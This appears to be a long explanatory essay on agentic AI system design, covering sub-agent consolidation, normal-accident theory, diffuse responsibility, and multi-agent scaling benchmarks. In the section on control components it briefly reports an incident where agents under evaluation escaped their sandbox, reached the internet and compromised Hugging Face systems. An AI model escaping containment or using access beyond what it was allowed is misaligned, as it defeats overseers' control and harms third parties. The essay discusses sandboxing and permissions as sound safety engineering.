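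The pattern is uneven, though. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) looks at what happened when the software company Ramp moved models from their own harnesses to a generic one. The strongest models lost little or nothing, but GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 percentage points, while Muse Wonder, which is about as capable on a general index, lost 0.8.

McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, expects that models will keep absorbing what the harness used to do and that engineers will keep deleting what the models have absorbed. Builders can prepare for this. According to *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), Anthropic designed its hosted agent service around interfaces that stay the same while the harnesses behind them change.

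### Systems that copy the organisation chart

Weak models explain only some of the accumulation. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Building agents: When to fold subagents into your main agent loop*, advice for large companies by Diane Sarkis. It traces much of the accumulation to the way companies divide their work. Each product or function belongs to a team, and each team builds its own agent. A central platform team then puts an orchestrator on top. The resulting system copies the company's organisation chart. This is an example of Conway's law, the observation that organisations design systems that mirror their own lines of communication.

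The designs that companies propose to Anthropic often add components in the same order. They start with a classifier that sorts requests by what the user seems to want, then add a fixed series of reasoning steps, categories for different kinds of user, separate branches for recommendations, and finally a multi-agent orchestrator over all of it. Sarkis writes that the model no longer needs most of this structure. One clear system prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm limits on the output would cover most of the need.

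When every team ships its own sub-agent, a company can end up with hundreds that overlap, with no common standards and no specific owner. Teams also add sentences to the same instructions until the rules conflict, and Sarkis calls the result a "Frankenprompt". At the kitchen shop, the legal team might add that the agent must never admit fault, and the customer care team that it must always begin by apologising for the shop's mistake. Each rule makes sense to the team that wrote it, but the model can't follow both when a customer reports that a kettle arrived cracked.

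The tests are divided in the same way. Each team writes tests for its own part and tunes that part to pass them, nobody maintains the whole set, and managers base decisions on the scores. Suppose the shop's warranty team tests whether its sub-agent offers repairs, and the returns team tests whether its own offers refunds. Both teams could report excellent results without anyone having tested how the system responds to a customer who is entitled to either and wants to know which is quicker.

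Nobody removes anything under these conditions. Customers complain when a component is missing, but not when an unnecessary one makes the system slightly slower and more expensive. Removing it would also take someone with authority over several teams' work.

Engineers add some components without any complaint to prompt them. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's series about one company's agent, describes how its author repeatedly thought the system needed sub-agents and each time found a more natural alternative. The author built them anyway because the problem was interesting, and found that they weren't particularly important to the company's work. They later proved extremely useful for a different purpose, letting ordinary code pass one specific judgement to a model. Experiences like this make engineers reluctant to delete components.

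### One agent with skills

Sarkis recommends merging many of these sub-agents into one agent with "skills", which are sets of instructions that the model loads only when it needs them. Until then, its context contains just a short description of each skill. The system can treat tools the same way. The shop split its agent because the instructions for returns, warranties, missing parcels and vouchers had become too much for one prompt. With skills, one agent could handle all four subjects and read the voucher rules only when a case involved a voucher. Sarkis reports that Anthropic has cut Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for its more advanced models, partly by loading skills and tools on demand.

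The main benefit is that one agent has the result of every earlier step. In *Why we rebuilt the agent*, the company Respan reports that its first agent was a router that passed each message to a specialist for logs, evaluators, automations or another subject. The router received only the specialist's summary, so small constraints and the steps behind a conclusion were lost at each handoff, and the router chose its next step without them.

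Sierra, a company that helps businesses build agents, had a similar experience with the agents it made for its own staff, according to an essay by Chi Jianqiang (2026) on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Sierra had separate agents for customer service, data analysis, engineering and sales. Employees had to work out which one to ask, and tasks that crossed departments lost their context. Sierra merged the agents into one, called Pinecone, which employees reach through one account and one continuous thread. Pinecone still connects to various systems and models, so the merger simplified what employees deal with but may have removed fewer components than it seems to have.

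Sarkis gives few details of the evidence for this advice. In comparisons across several companies, a single agent with skills frequently beat both a sub-agent design and one giant prompt on quality, often with lower cost and less delay. One customer's single agent ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent system. Another customer's specialist agents, about a dozen in all, slowed its customer service and made it hard to keep a consistent voice. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, a German report on the advice, that Anthropic doesn't name the customers and that its article also promotes its own migration tools. However, Anthropic sells tokens and sub-agents usually use more of them, so the advice runs against one of its commercial interests.

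Merging sub-agents can also cause new failures. Cornelißen describes a support agent that became faster after a merger but began answering a question about a delivery date itself, instead of looking the date up through a shipping specialist as the old system had. Sarkis therefore advises companies to write about ten model tasks with known good answers before they change anything, and to start with sub-agents that wait for one another or use the same data. Sarkis recommends merging one sub-agent at a time and checking which tasks have gone wrong, since a stable average can hide a new failure. Companies should also run each task more than once, because in one example the fault appeared in only one of two runs.

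Sarkis still recommends sub-agents in much the same situations as Anthropic's earlier guide: a crowded context, parallel tasks and trouble choosing tools. Sarkis wants a measurable fall in performance before a team splits an agent because of crowding, and adds conflicting instructions in the prompt as a reason to split. Sarkis also warns about conflicting instructions in the Frankenprompt, so a company with that problem could reasonably split its agent or rewrite its prompt, though rewriting is less work to try first.

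### Divided decisions

Cognition objects to multi-agent systems more because they divide a job than because their parts become outdated. Yan imagines asking for a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One sub-agent has to build the moving background and another the bird. The first misunderstands its task and makes scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that doesn't move like the one in the original. The final agent then has to combine these mismatched parts.

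Sending both sub-agents the original request is of limited help, because the earlier conversation and tool results may also affect what the request means. Yan's first principle is therefore that agents should share their full traces. But even two agents that share all the earlier history can't see each other's work as they do it, so they might choose different visual styles. The second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and conflicting decisions give bad results. Yan concluded that builders should by default rule out any design that violates either principle, and that the simplest safe design is one agent working through the job in order. For very long jobs, Yan suggested adding an extra component, a separate model that compresses the history.

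Ten months later, Yan revised part of this in *Multi-Agents* (2026). Cognition now uses several agents on one task, but only one of them writes the code. A separate review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin submits, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. These are Cognition's own figures for its own product. The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the coding agent beforehand, which is an exception to the first principle from 2025. It then has less material to read and can question instructions that the coding agent simply followed. Yan still considers large groups of agents negotiating with each other "mostly a distraction".

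The developers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had made a similar case when GPT-4o was a leading model. Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* uses the example of CodeR, a system in which separate agents plan the work, reproduce a bug, locate it, edit the code and verify the repair. If the verifier needs to search for the faulty files to check its answer, it can't, because only the agent that locates bugs has the search tools. Neubig preferred one agent with general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web, except where one agent has access to privileged information or where agents act for different people.

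### What better models leave in place

A better model makes some components unnecessary, but it also leads people to attempt harder work. Yan reports that use of Devin among Cognition's largest business customers grew about eightfold in six months, and that people running so many agents were held up by managing, planning and reviewing. Some wrote scripts that had Devins manage other Devins. Rajasekaran expects the range of useful harness designs to move but not shrink as models improve, and recommends that builders respond to a new model by removing some parts and adding others that would not have worked before.

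Some components become more useful with a better model. Anthropic tested compaction on BrowseComp with three models. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much compaction it was allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 improved with more compaction and reached 68%, and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The models differ in other ways, so compaction doesn't account for the whole difference in scores. Still, an engineer who correctly deleted compaction after testing it on Sonnet 4.5 would have needed to restore it to get the improvement on Opus 4.5.

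This helps to explain why Anthropic publishes advice both for and against dividing work among several agents. In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic says that single agents handle most business workflows well and that several agents can sometimes add value. At its developer conference that year, Mittal (2026) led a workshop, *Compose multi-agent systems with Skills and MCP*, on splitting up a single overloaded agent. Sarkis's article, published a few months later, is about putting such agents back together. The advice is compatible if the builder measures what each split contributes to a particular task, but a team looking for a rule could find support for either splitting or combining agents.

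Components that exist for control are harder to call obsolete, because a weak sandbox becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more capable. Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, written for the software company Red Hat, accepts that capabilities are moving into the model but argues that permissions, sandboxing and policy have to be enforced outside it. Shaket points to an incident in July 2026, when agents under evaluation at a leading AI lab escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

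Anthropic suggests dedicated tools for actions that need a security boundary, especially those that are hard to reverse. A general tool for running commands gives the harness only a line of text, which is harder to check than the separate values a dedicated refund tool requires. In one mode of Claude Code, a second instance of Claude reads each command and judges whether it is safe. This reduces the need for dedicated tools, but Anthropic limits the approach to tasks whose general direction the user trusts.

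If the kitchen shop moves to a better model, its engineers can rerun old conversations without the planner and check whether the voucher refunds are still correct. They can't use the same test to decide whether to drop the cap on refunds, because few of those conversations will be from people trying to steal.

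## The case that interacting components make behaviour unpredictable and responsibility unclear

On the third view of how agentic systems grow, the main danger is that parts which each work as intended can together do something that nobody designed or approved. It is then also unclear who should answer for the result. Engineers who add or remove components usually change one part, rerun some conversations and see whether the results improve. On this view, that method misses the danger. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that engineers have to understand both how each component is defined and how it contributes to the larger system's behaviour.

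The argument is older than language models. Its main sources are a sociologist's study of industrial accidents, a warning from Google engineers about machine learning, and the problem in political philosophy of assigning blame in large organisations.

### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he attributes the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made things worse, and over half the reactor core melted.

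Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of a system. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see, or cannot understand in time. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part quickly affects the rest, the steps follow a fixed order and cannot wait, and there is little slack if something goes wrong. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so a failure is easy to understand even when nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

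Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999) that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way that defeats the safeguards, and the trouble will spread before anyone understands it. He called such accidents normal because these systems will eventually produce them, even though they may be very rare.

One of the book's examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped over a wreck in the Mississippi. The wreck cut the hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the warm pump room, became thinner, and leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The cargo could affect the engines because the two were close together, although no designer had connected them.

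The components of an agentic system are close together in a similar sense. Policy passages, customer notes, tool results and sub-agents' summaries can all end up as text in one context window, where any of it can affect how the model interprets the rest. A note about a customer can change how the model applies a refund rule even though no engineer linked the notes to the rules. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in 2018 and named opacity and the speed of interactions among the reasons to expect normal accidents.

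Perrow also doubted that adding safeguards would solve the problem, because each one makes the system more complex and may create a new kind of accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a case from 1966, when a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. An evaluator in an agentic system is a safeguard of this kind. If it wrongly triggers a retry of a refund that has already been paid, the customer may get the money twice.

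Perrow's definition requires at least two failures, however small, so his theory doesn't cover accidents in which every part works. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example of such an accident. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal, expected noise. The engineers of the onboard software had understood such signals to indicate landing, so the software shut the engines down too early. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs, the software and the engines all met their requirements.

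### A refund with no faulty part

The kitchen shop could have a similar accident. Suppose a customer returns a $250 mixer. The outside vendor's tracking tool shows "delivered" once the box reaches a collection point near the warehouse, as the vendor's documentation explains. The evidence sub-agent accurately reports that the carrier has delivered the return. The policy sub-agent correctly finds that the shop refunds returns delivered within 30 days. The evaluator confirms that the proposed refund matches the policy, and the refund tool pays the customer. But the box is still at the collection point, and nobody has looked inside. The shop has begun refunding goods it has not received, which no manager would have approved.

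Memory then makes the problem worse. After the conversation, the system writes a note that it refunded the customer on the basis of the delivery scan and that the customer was satisfied. When the same customer returns something else, the model may take the note as evidence that a scan is enough for a refund. The sequence takes seconds, so nobody has time to notice and intervene.

Perrow identified a dilemma about who should be in charge of such a system. Because it is tightly coupled, it needs central control, since only someone at the top can see the whole system and respond at once. But it is also complex, and only someone close to the work can make sense of an odd detail, so it needs local judgement too. The shop's orchestrator is authorised to stop the refund but receives only summaries. The evidence sub-agent receives the full tracking record, including the collection point's address,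 but is instructed only to check whether the carrier has delivered the box.

In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026), Hu, Huang and colleagues describe the same pattern in general terms. They imagine an agent made from separately written skills. Each skill has passed a safety review, but the combination breaks regulations in a way that no review of a single skill could have detected.

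The claim that every component "works as intended" is hard to support when one of them is a language model. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, point out that engineers normally build a system from parts whose behaviour they can guarantee, and nobody can give that guarantee for a language model. Their example is an agent that books travel to a conference. One time it books a return flight after the last session, and the next time it books one for the morning of the same day because the ticket is on sale. More careful instructions would prevent this mistake, but only if the user thought of it. Other agents may also act on the booking before the user notices, which leaves many steps to undo. The argument from interactions therefore assumes that the parts are sound, which is more than builders can prove.

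### Changing anything changes everything

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the idea of technical debt in 1992. A quick solution is like a loan, because it saves time now but creates extra work later. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argues that machine learning systems build up debt that is hard to find because it lies in the relations between parts rather than in any particular piece of code.

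The best-known principle in "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model makes predictions from a hundred input signals and the typical values of one signal change, the importance the model gives to the other ninety-nine may change too. Adding or removing a signal, or altering a setting, can have the same effect, so engineers can't improve one part in isolation.

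One source of this debt is the *correction cascade*. A team that has a model for one problem trains a second model to adapt its output to a slightly different problem, and later perhaps a third to correct the second. Each correction depends on the errors of the model before it, and eventually improving any single model can make the whole system worse. Another source is the *undeclared consumer*, a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the team that maintains the model. Old code can also be dangerous. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

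Agentic systems have their own versions of these problems. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, call the build-up of instructions that produces Sarkis's Frankenprompt a "prompt cascade". One of the three observed an insurance workflow in which agents for car, home and life policies ran in sequence. The design was logical, but a change to one agent could require rechecking the whole chain. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) finds undeclared consumers where agents share intermediate results without a defined interface. At the kitchen shop, the marketing team might start using the customer notes to decide who gets a voucher. Engineers who later shorten the notes to save tokens would then change who gets one without knowing it.

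The analogy with the older systems is imperfect. Sculley and colleagues mainly had in mind models that adjust their weights to new data, so a change in one signal alters the model itself. Adding a tool leaves the shop's language model unchanged but affects its behaviour through the context window, and sometimes the effect will be negligible. The principle is a good reason to test for side effects, but engineers can't use it to predict how large they will be.

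### Pairs, combinations and chains

A system with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The refund agent's eight kinds of component make 28 pairs, and a ninth would add eight more. The system cannot run without the model, but an engineer could switch the other seven on or off in 128 combinations. The components in most pairs probably affect each other very little. Perrow wrote that planned, visible interactions predominate even in the most complex systems. But an engineer doesn't know in advance which few of the 28 pairs will cause trouble.

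Two components can each help and still be a poor combination. The following success rates are invented:

| Version of the refund agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% |
| Baseline with component A | 74% |
| Baseline with component B | 73% |
| Baseline with both | 71% |

Component A adds 4 percentage points and component B adds 3, so if their effects simply added up, the version with both would succeed 77% of the time. It succeeds 71% of the time. The difference is the interaction between them:

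71 − 74 − 73 + 70 = −6 points

Suppose A is memory and B is retrieval. The agent keeps promises it made to customers when it has only memory, and applies the current policy when it has only retrieval. With both, it sometimes has a note promising a refund and a policy page forbidding it, and it stalls or follows the wrong one. If two teams develop these components at the same time and compare each with the baseline, both tests will show an improvement. A team that added retrieval to the version with memory could discover the fall from 74% to 71%, but detecting a difference that small reliably takes roughly 3,500 conversations with each version by the usual statistical standards.

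Long tasks have an arithmetic of their own. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent, the probability that all *n* steps succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(all succeed) = *p*ⁿ

If each of twenty steps succeeds 98% of the time, all twenty will succeed about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). For a hundred such steps, the figure is about 13%. To reach 95% over twenty steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

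This calculation understates agents' reliability if something in the system corrects errors. Suppose an evaluator catches and repairs three quarters of the mistakes at each step. The error rate per step then falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the chance of a run with no uncorrected errors rises from 67% to about 90%. Agents also correct themselves when a tool returns an error or a program fails to run.

The improvement depends on the evaluator making different mistakes from the agent it checks. Lattimer and colleagues warned that copies of one model may accept the same wrong answer. If the evaluator catches only a tenth of the errors, the chance of a clean run is about 70%, barely higher than without an evaluator. The calculation can also be too optimistic when the 98% comes from testing each step separately with complete information. In the assembled system, a step may have to work from another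 agent's summary and so succeed less often.

Shared errors can also make the average success rate misleadingly high. Suppose the same 2% of customers confuse the model at every step, and no other customers do. Then 98% of runs succeed, rather than the 67% the formula predicts, because all the errors fall in the same 2% of runs. But the agent fails those customers every time, and running it again or asking another copy of the model won't help them.

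Sculley and colleagues also describe how improving one model in a system that combines several can make the whole system less accurate, if the improved model's remaining errors coincide more closely with the errors of the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shop's agent proposes a wrong refund in 10% of cases and the evaluator misses one in ten of these, so the shop pays a wrong refund in 1% of cases. A newer model proposes a wrong refund in only 6% of cases, but these are cases the evaluator also tends to get wrong, and it misses half of them. The shop now pays a wrong refund in 3% of cases, three times the earlier rate, even though the agent makes fewer errors.

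### Many hands

Several people contributed to the refund for the unseen mixer, and each could reasonably blame the others. The vendor chose an unusual meaning for "delivered". An engineer connected the tool without reading the documentation closely. Another wrote a planner that waits for delivery but not for inspection, and the risk team built an evaluator that checks refunds only against the written policy.

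Political philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He rejected two common answers, hierarchical and collective responsibility, which in the shop would mean blaming whoever was in charge or the company as a whole. He thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and he defended judging individuals by what they caused and what they willed. Officials then need an excuse that bears on one of these, such as that they made no difference or could not have known, and others can examine whether the excuse is good enough.

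Philosophers also distinguish a *responsibility void*, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from *fragmented responsibility*, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The mixer refund looks like fragmented responsibility. The engineer can answer for the unread documentation and the risk team for the narrow check, but neither chose to pay for goods the shop had not received. Leveson and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry accident. Different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable without knowing how these decisions would interact, and each decision may have been correct in its own limited context.

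People have more excuses when software is involved. Developers often treat bugs as unavoidable, staff blame the computer, and companies may own a program without accepting liability for what it does. An agent that appears to make its own decisions is especially convenient to blame. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, add that AI developers escape responsibility when organisations treat failures as inevitable and unpredictable. A company can use normal accident theory as this kind of excuse, by citing it to argue that nobody could have prevented what happened.

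The parties also have little reason to look for bad combinations beforehand. Hu and colleagues argue that in an open market for skills, a supplier who tests how its skill behaves alongside others bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit, so each supplier does better by testing only its own product. After an accident, they can blame each other. Encyclopedia.com's article *Normal Accidents* recounts how Lake Peigneur disappeared within seven hours in an accident involving an oil rig and a mine. The oil company, Texaco, and the mine's owner, Diamond Crystal, blamed each other.

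### The moral crumple zone

When an investigation can't settle on a cause in the system, blame tends to fall on the human closest to the accident. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the rest of the system.

Kroll and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 2018 accident in which an Uber automated driving system failed to recognise a cyclist and the car struck and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver was there as a backup, but people who monitor an automated system without controlling it become complacent and lose track of what is happening. The same applies to a nurse who checks a medical chatbot's recommendations and is blamed for missing a dangerous one.

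In an analysis of the crash of Air France flight 447, Elish explains how certification can add to the problem. No certification covered the interaction between the autopilot and the pilots. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its own certification, so the only malfunction that could be found was in the pilots. Testing components separately can have the same effect in an agentic system, because if every software component has passed its test, the person at the end looks like the only part that failed.

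Suppose the kitchen shop responds to the mixer refund by having an employee approve every refund over $200. She reviews 200 refunds a day, each with a line on her screen such as "return delivered, within policy, recommend refund". She approves the next refund for a mixer nobody has seen because nothing on the screen distinguishes it from a proper one. She is the only person named in the record, but the shop made her responsible for the decision without giving her the information she needed to make it. She may also have been careless in some cases, which the idea of a moral crumple zone doesn't rule out.

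### Whether builders can prevent such accidents

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity makes interactions harder to foresee and test, but they reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They point out that accident rates do not match his classification of industries. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and commercial flying is very safe. Mining, which he rated as less complex and less tightly coupled, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some systems' properties partly from how often they had accidents, which would make his theory circular.

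Perrow also later conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought, because many computers failed over the date when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated. He did not count Chernobyl as a normal accident, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes, but Kroll and colleagues use it as a leading example of a disaster in which the components worked as their designers had imagined. Experts disagree about even one of the most closely studied accidents in history, so a company will have trouble deciding whether its own accident was normal in Perrow's sense.

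Leveson and colleagues treat safety as a problem of control. Engineers start from the losses they want to prevent and state the constraints that would prevent them, for example that the power must never be on while the access door is open. They then make some part of the system responsible for enforcing each constraint and ensure that part has accurate information about the system's state. The kitchen shop could require that it never pays for a return until the warehouse has received and checked the item. The refund tool would enforce this using the warehouse's own record, not what the sub-agents had written. The shop would not need to predict which mixture of notes, plans and summaries might lead to a premature request. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which designers can put on a ship without foreseeing every possible cause of sinking.

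This works well for harms that the shop can name in advance and block at one point. It helps less with a requirement such as "do not mislead customers about their rights", because no database field shows whether a reply is misleading. Someone also has to think of the constraint, and the shop might not do so until after the mixer refund.

Engineers can also loosen the coupling. According to Leveson and colleagues, air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. The shop could hold each refund for a day, or keep customer notes out of the refund decision. But loosely coupled systems are often less efficient, and the hold would make customers wait longer for their money.

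Better interfaces between components would help in some cases. Nowaczyk recommends fixed formats and checks in ordinary code, as do Hydari and colleagues. Dignum and Dignum would also give messages between agents a defined meaning, as older multi-agent systems did. One agent could then ask another when a guest will arrive and specify that the answer must come from existing records. If the question were in ordinary language, the second agent might contact the guest and reveal who wanted to know. But a fixed format would not have prevented the mixer refund if it allowed the word "delivered", which the vendor and the shop understood differently. Sculley and colleagues give a more basic reason to doubt this approach, which is that engineers use machine learning precisely where they can't write down the behaviour they want.

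Duplicating safeguards is a poor substitute for these measures. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second O-ring in case the first failed, but when the first failed it caused the second to fail too, and confidence in the backup contributed to the decision to launch. A shop that adds a second evaluator built on the same model risks similar false confidence.

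Another group of researchers rejected Perrow's pessimism after studying organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that did dangerous work with excellent safety records. *Organizing for Reliability* describes the best of them as "nearly error free". The researchers credited technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, and front-line staff with the authority to act. Leveson and colleagues reply that these organisations were loosely coupled, had almost complete knowledge of their technology and rarely changed it. A company whose agent depends on a frequently updated outside model lacks that knowledge and stability.

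One practice transfers in part. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, because aborting puts the aircraft in a safe state. Similarly, the shop could let any component stop a payment but require approval from several to release one. Leveson and colleagues warn that this works only when stopping is safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing can fly too close to an aircraft taking off from another runway. Stopping a payment also harms a customer who is owed $250 and can't get it.

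Perrow's claim of inevitability is therefore too strong for agentic systems, because their builders can choose how tightly to couple the components and can block some harms outright. But his critics agree with him that nobody can judge a component's safety by examining it alone, which is the point that matters most for testing. Leveson and colleagues give the example of a valve, whose safety depends on how it relates to the rest of the plant. By the same reasoning, someone may still need to examine each of the 28 pairs of components together, even if every component has passed its own tests.

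Complexity also removes less responsibility than the many-hands argument implies. Hu and colleagues propose that a party bears some responsibility whenever it contributed to a harm that a reasonably informed party in its position could have foreseen, however many others contributed. They judge foreseeability by what the party should have known, so nobody can avoid responsibility by keeping poor records. The shop's engineer had access to documentation that explained what "delivered" meant. Once the shop has discovered one refund for an unseen mixer, it can no longer claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

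## Does adding a component improve the whole system?

Adding a component usually adds computation too, so a higher success rate may come from the extra tokens rather than from the component, as it partly did with Anthropic's research system. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) raised this objection and reported that simple methods, such as asking the model again after a failure, matched elaborate coding agents at lower cost. *Agentless*, published the same year, had the model follow a fixed sequence (find the faulty code, write a patch, test it) instead of choosing its own steps. It fixed more bugs than the open-source agents of the time, at low cost.

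*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) recommends that builders compare a multi-agent system with the best single agent they could run on the same total budget. Each message between agents counts against that budget twice, because one agent has to write it and another has to read it.

### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large comparison that comes close to this standard. The latest version covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one architecture and one benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

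One of the five architectures was a single agent. In the *independent* architecture, several agents worked separately and a final component joined their answers without comparing them. In the *centralised* architecture, an orchestrator directed the sub-agents and checked their work. In the *decentralised* architecture, the agents debated as equals. The *hybrid* architecture had an orchestrator but also let the agents talk to each other. All five had the same prompts, tools and budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. The single agent got more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone.

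The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark, and the change relative to that rate for the best and worst kind of team.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
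| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

These are relative changes, so the 80.8% gain on financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all the benchmarks and teams was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to how well the work divides. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news about a merger while a second searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these in turn and covered each thinly. In PlanCraft, making a diorite wall takes three moves: look up the recipe, put the stone in the grid, and craft. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to check the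 inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used up tokens that the team needed for reasoning.

Despite the equal budgets, centralised teams must have used more tokens in total than single agents, because they succeeded about as often overall (46.3% against 46.6%) but had only about a third as many successes per token. A company that pays by the token would therefore find the teams less attractive than the table suggests.

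### The 45% line

The best-known result is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A plausible reason is that the more often a single agent succeeds, the fewer failures it leaves for a team to fix, while the team still has to use part of its resources for coordination.

The figure comes from a regression, a formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results. Other terms aside, the effect of more agents in this formula is

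0.040 − 0.236 × *B*

where *B* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero when *B* is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

Both numbers are uncertain. The margin of error on 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if 0.236 were exact, the line could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 0.236 is only suggestive after a correction for the number of effects tested. Kim and colleagues still call this saturation their most robust finding, because one term remains significant when they allow for having only six benchmarks. But that term is the single agent's success rate by itself, and its positive sign means only that every architecture does better on tasks where a single agent does well.

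The benchmark averages fit the 45% line only loosely. At least one kind of team improved on the single agent on each of the three benchmarks where the single agent scored below 45%, and every kind did worse on SWE-bench Verified and PlanCraft, where it scored above. But on WorkBench, a decentralised team improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9%, and on Terminal-Bench, which is below the line, centralised teams did almost a fifth worse than the single agent. The line matched 15 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, although each of those scores came from only 20 tasks and could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The kitchen shop could take a high single-agent score as a reason to doubt that sub-agents will help, but it shouldn't treat 45% as a threshold.

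### Errors with and without a central check

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in each trace, how much extra work coordination failures caused, with a single agent set at 1. They do not measure how many more mistakes the agents made.

The difference in outcomes is far smaller. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents. Error amplification also had no significant effect on success once the regression controlled for the other measures.

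The independent teams were an unusually weak baseline, because the component that joined their answers didn't even take a vote. The comparison is decent evidence that a system needs some way to reconcile its agents' work. It is weaker evidence that the system needs an orchestrator in particular, since decentralised teams, which had no orchestrator, succeeded slightly more often (47.7%) than centralised ones.

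### What the formula can predict

Kim and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to four fifths of the configurations and predicting the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every fifth. The cross-validated R² was 0.373, meaning that the formula accounted for about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. Its typical error was only about 21% smaller than the error from predicting the average success rate every time.

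A much simpler formula, using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, did nearly as well, with an R² of 0.360. The coordination measures added little, presumably because Kim and colleagues gave each architecture the same value for a given measure on every benchmark, so the measure was only slightly more informative than the architecture's name.

The formula was much better at choosing among architectures. It picked the best of the five for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a formula that used only the model's capability. A formula can have a low R² and still rank architectures correctly, for example if it overestimates every one by 20 points.

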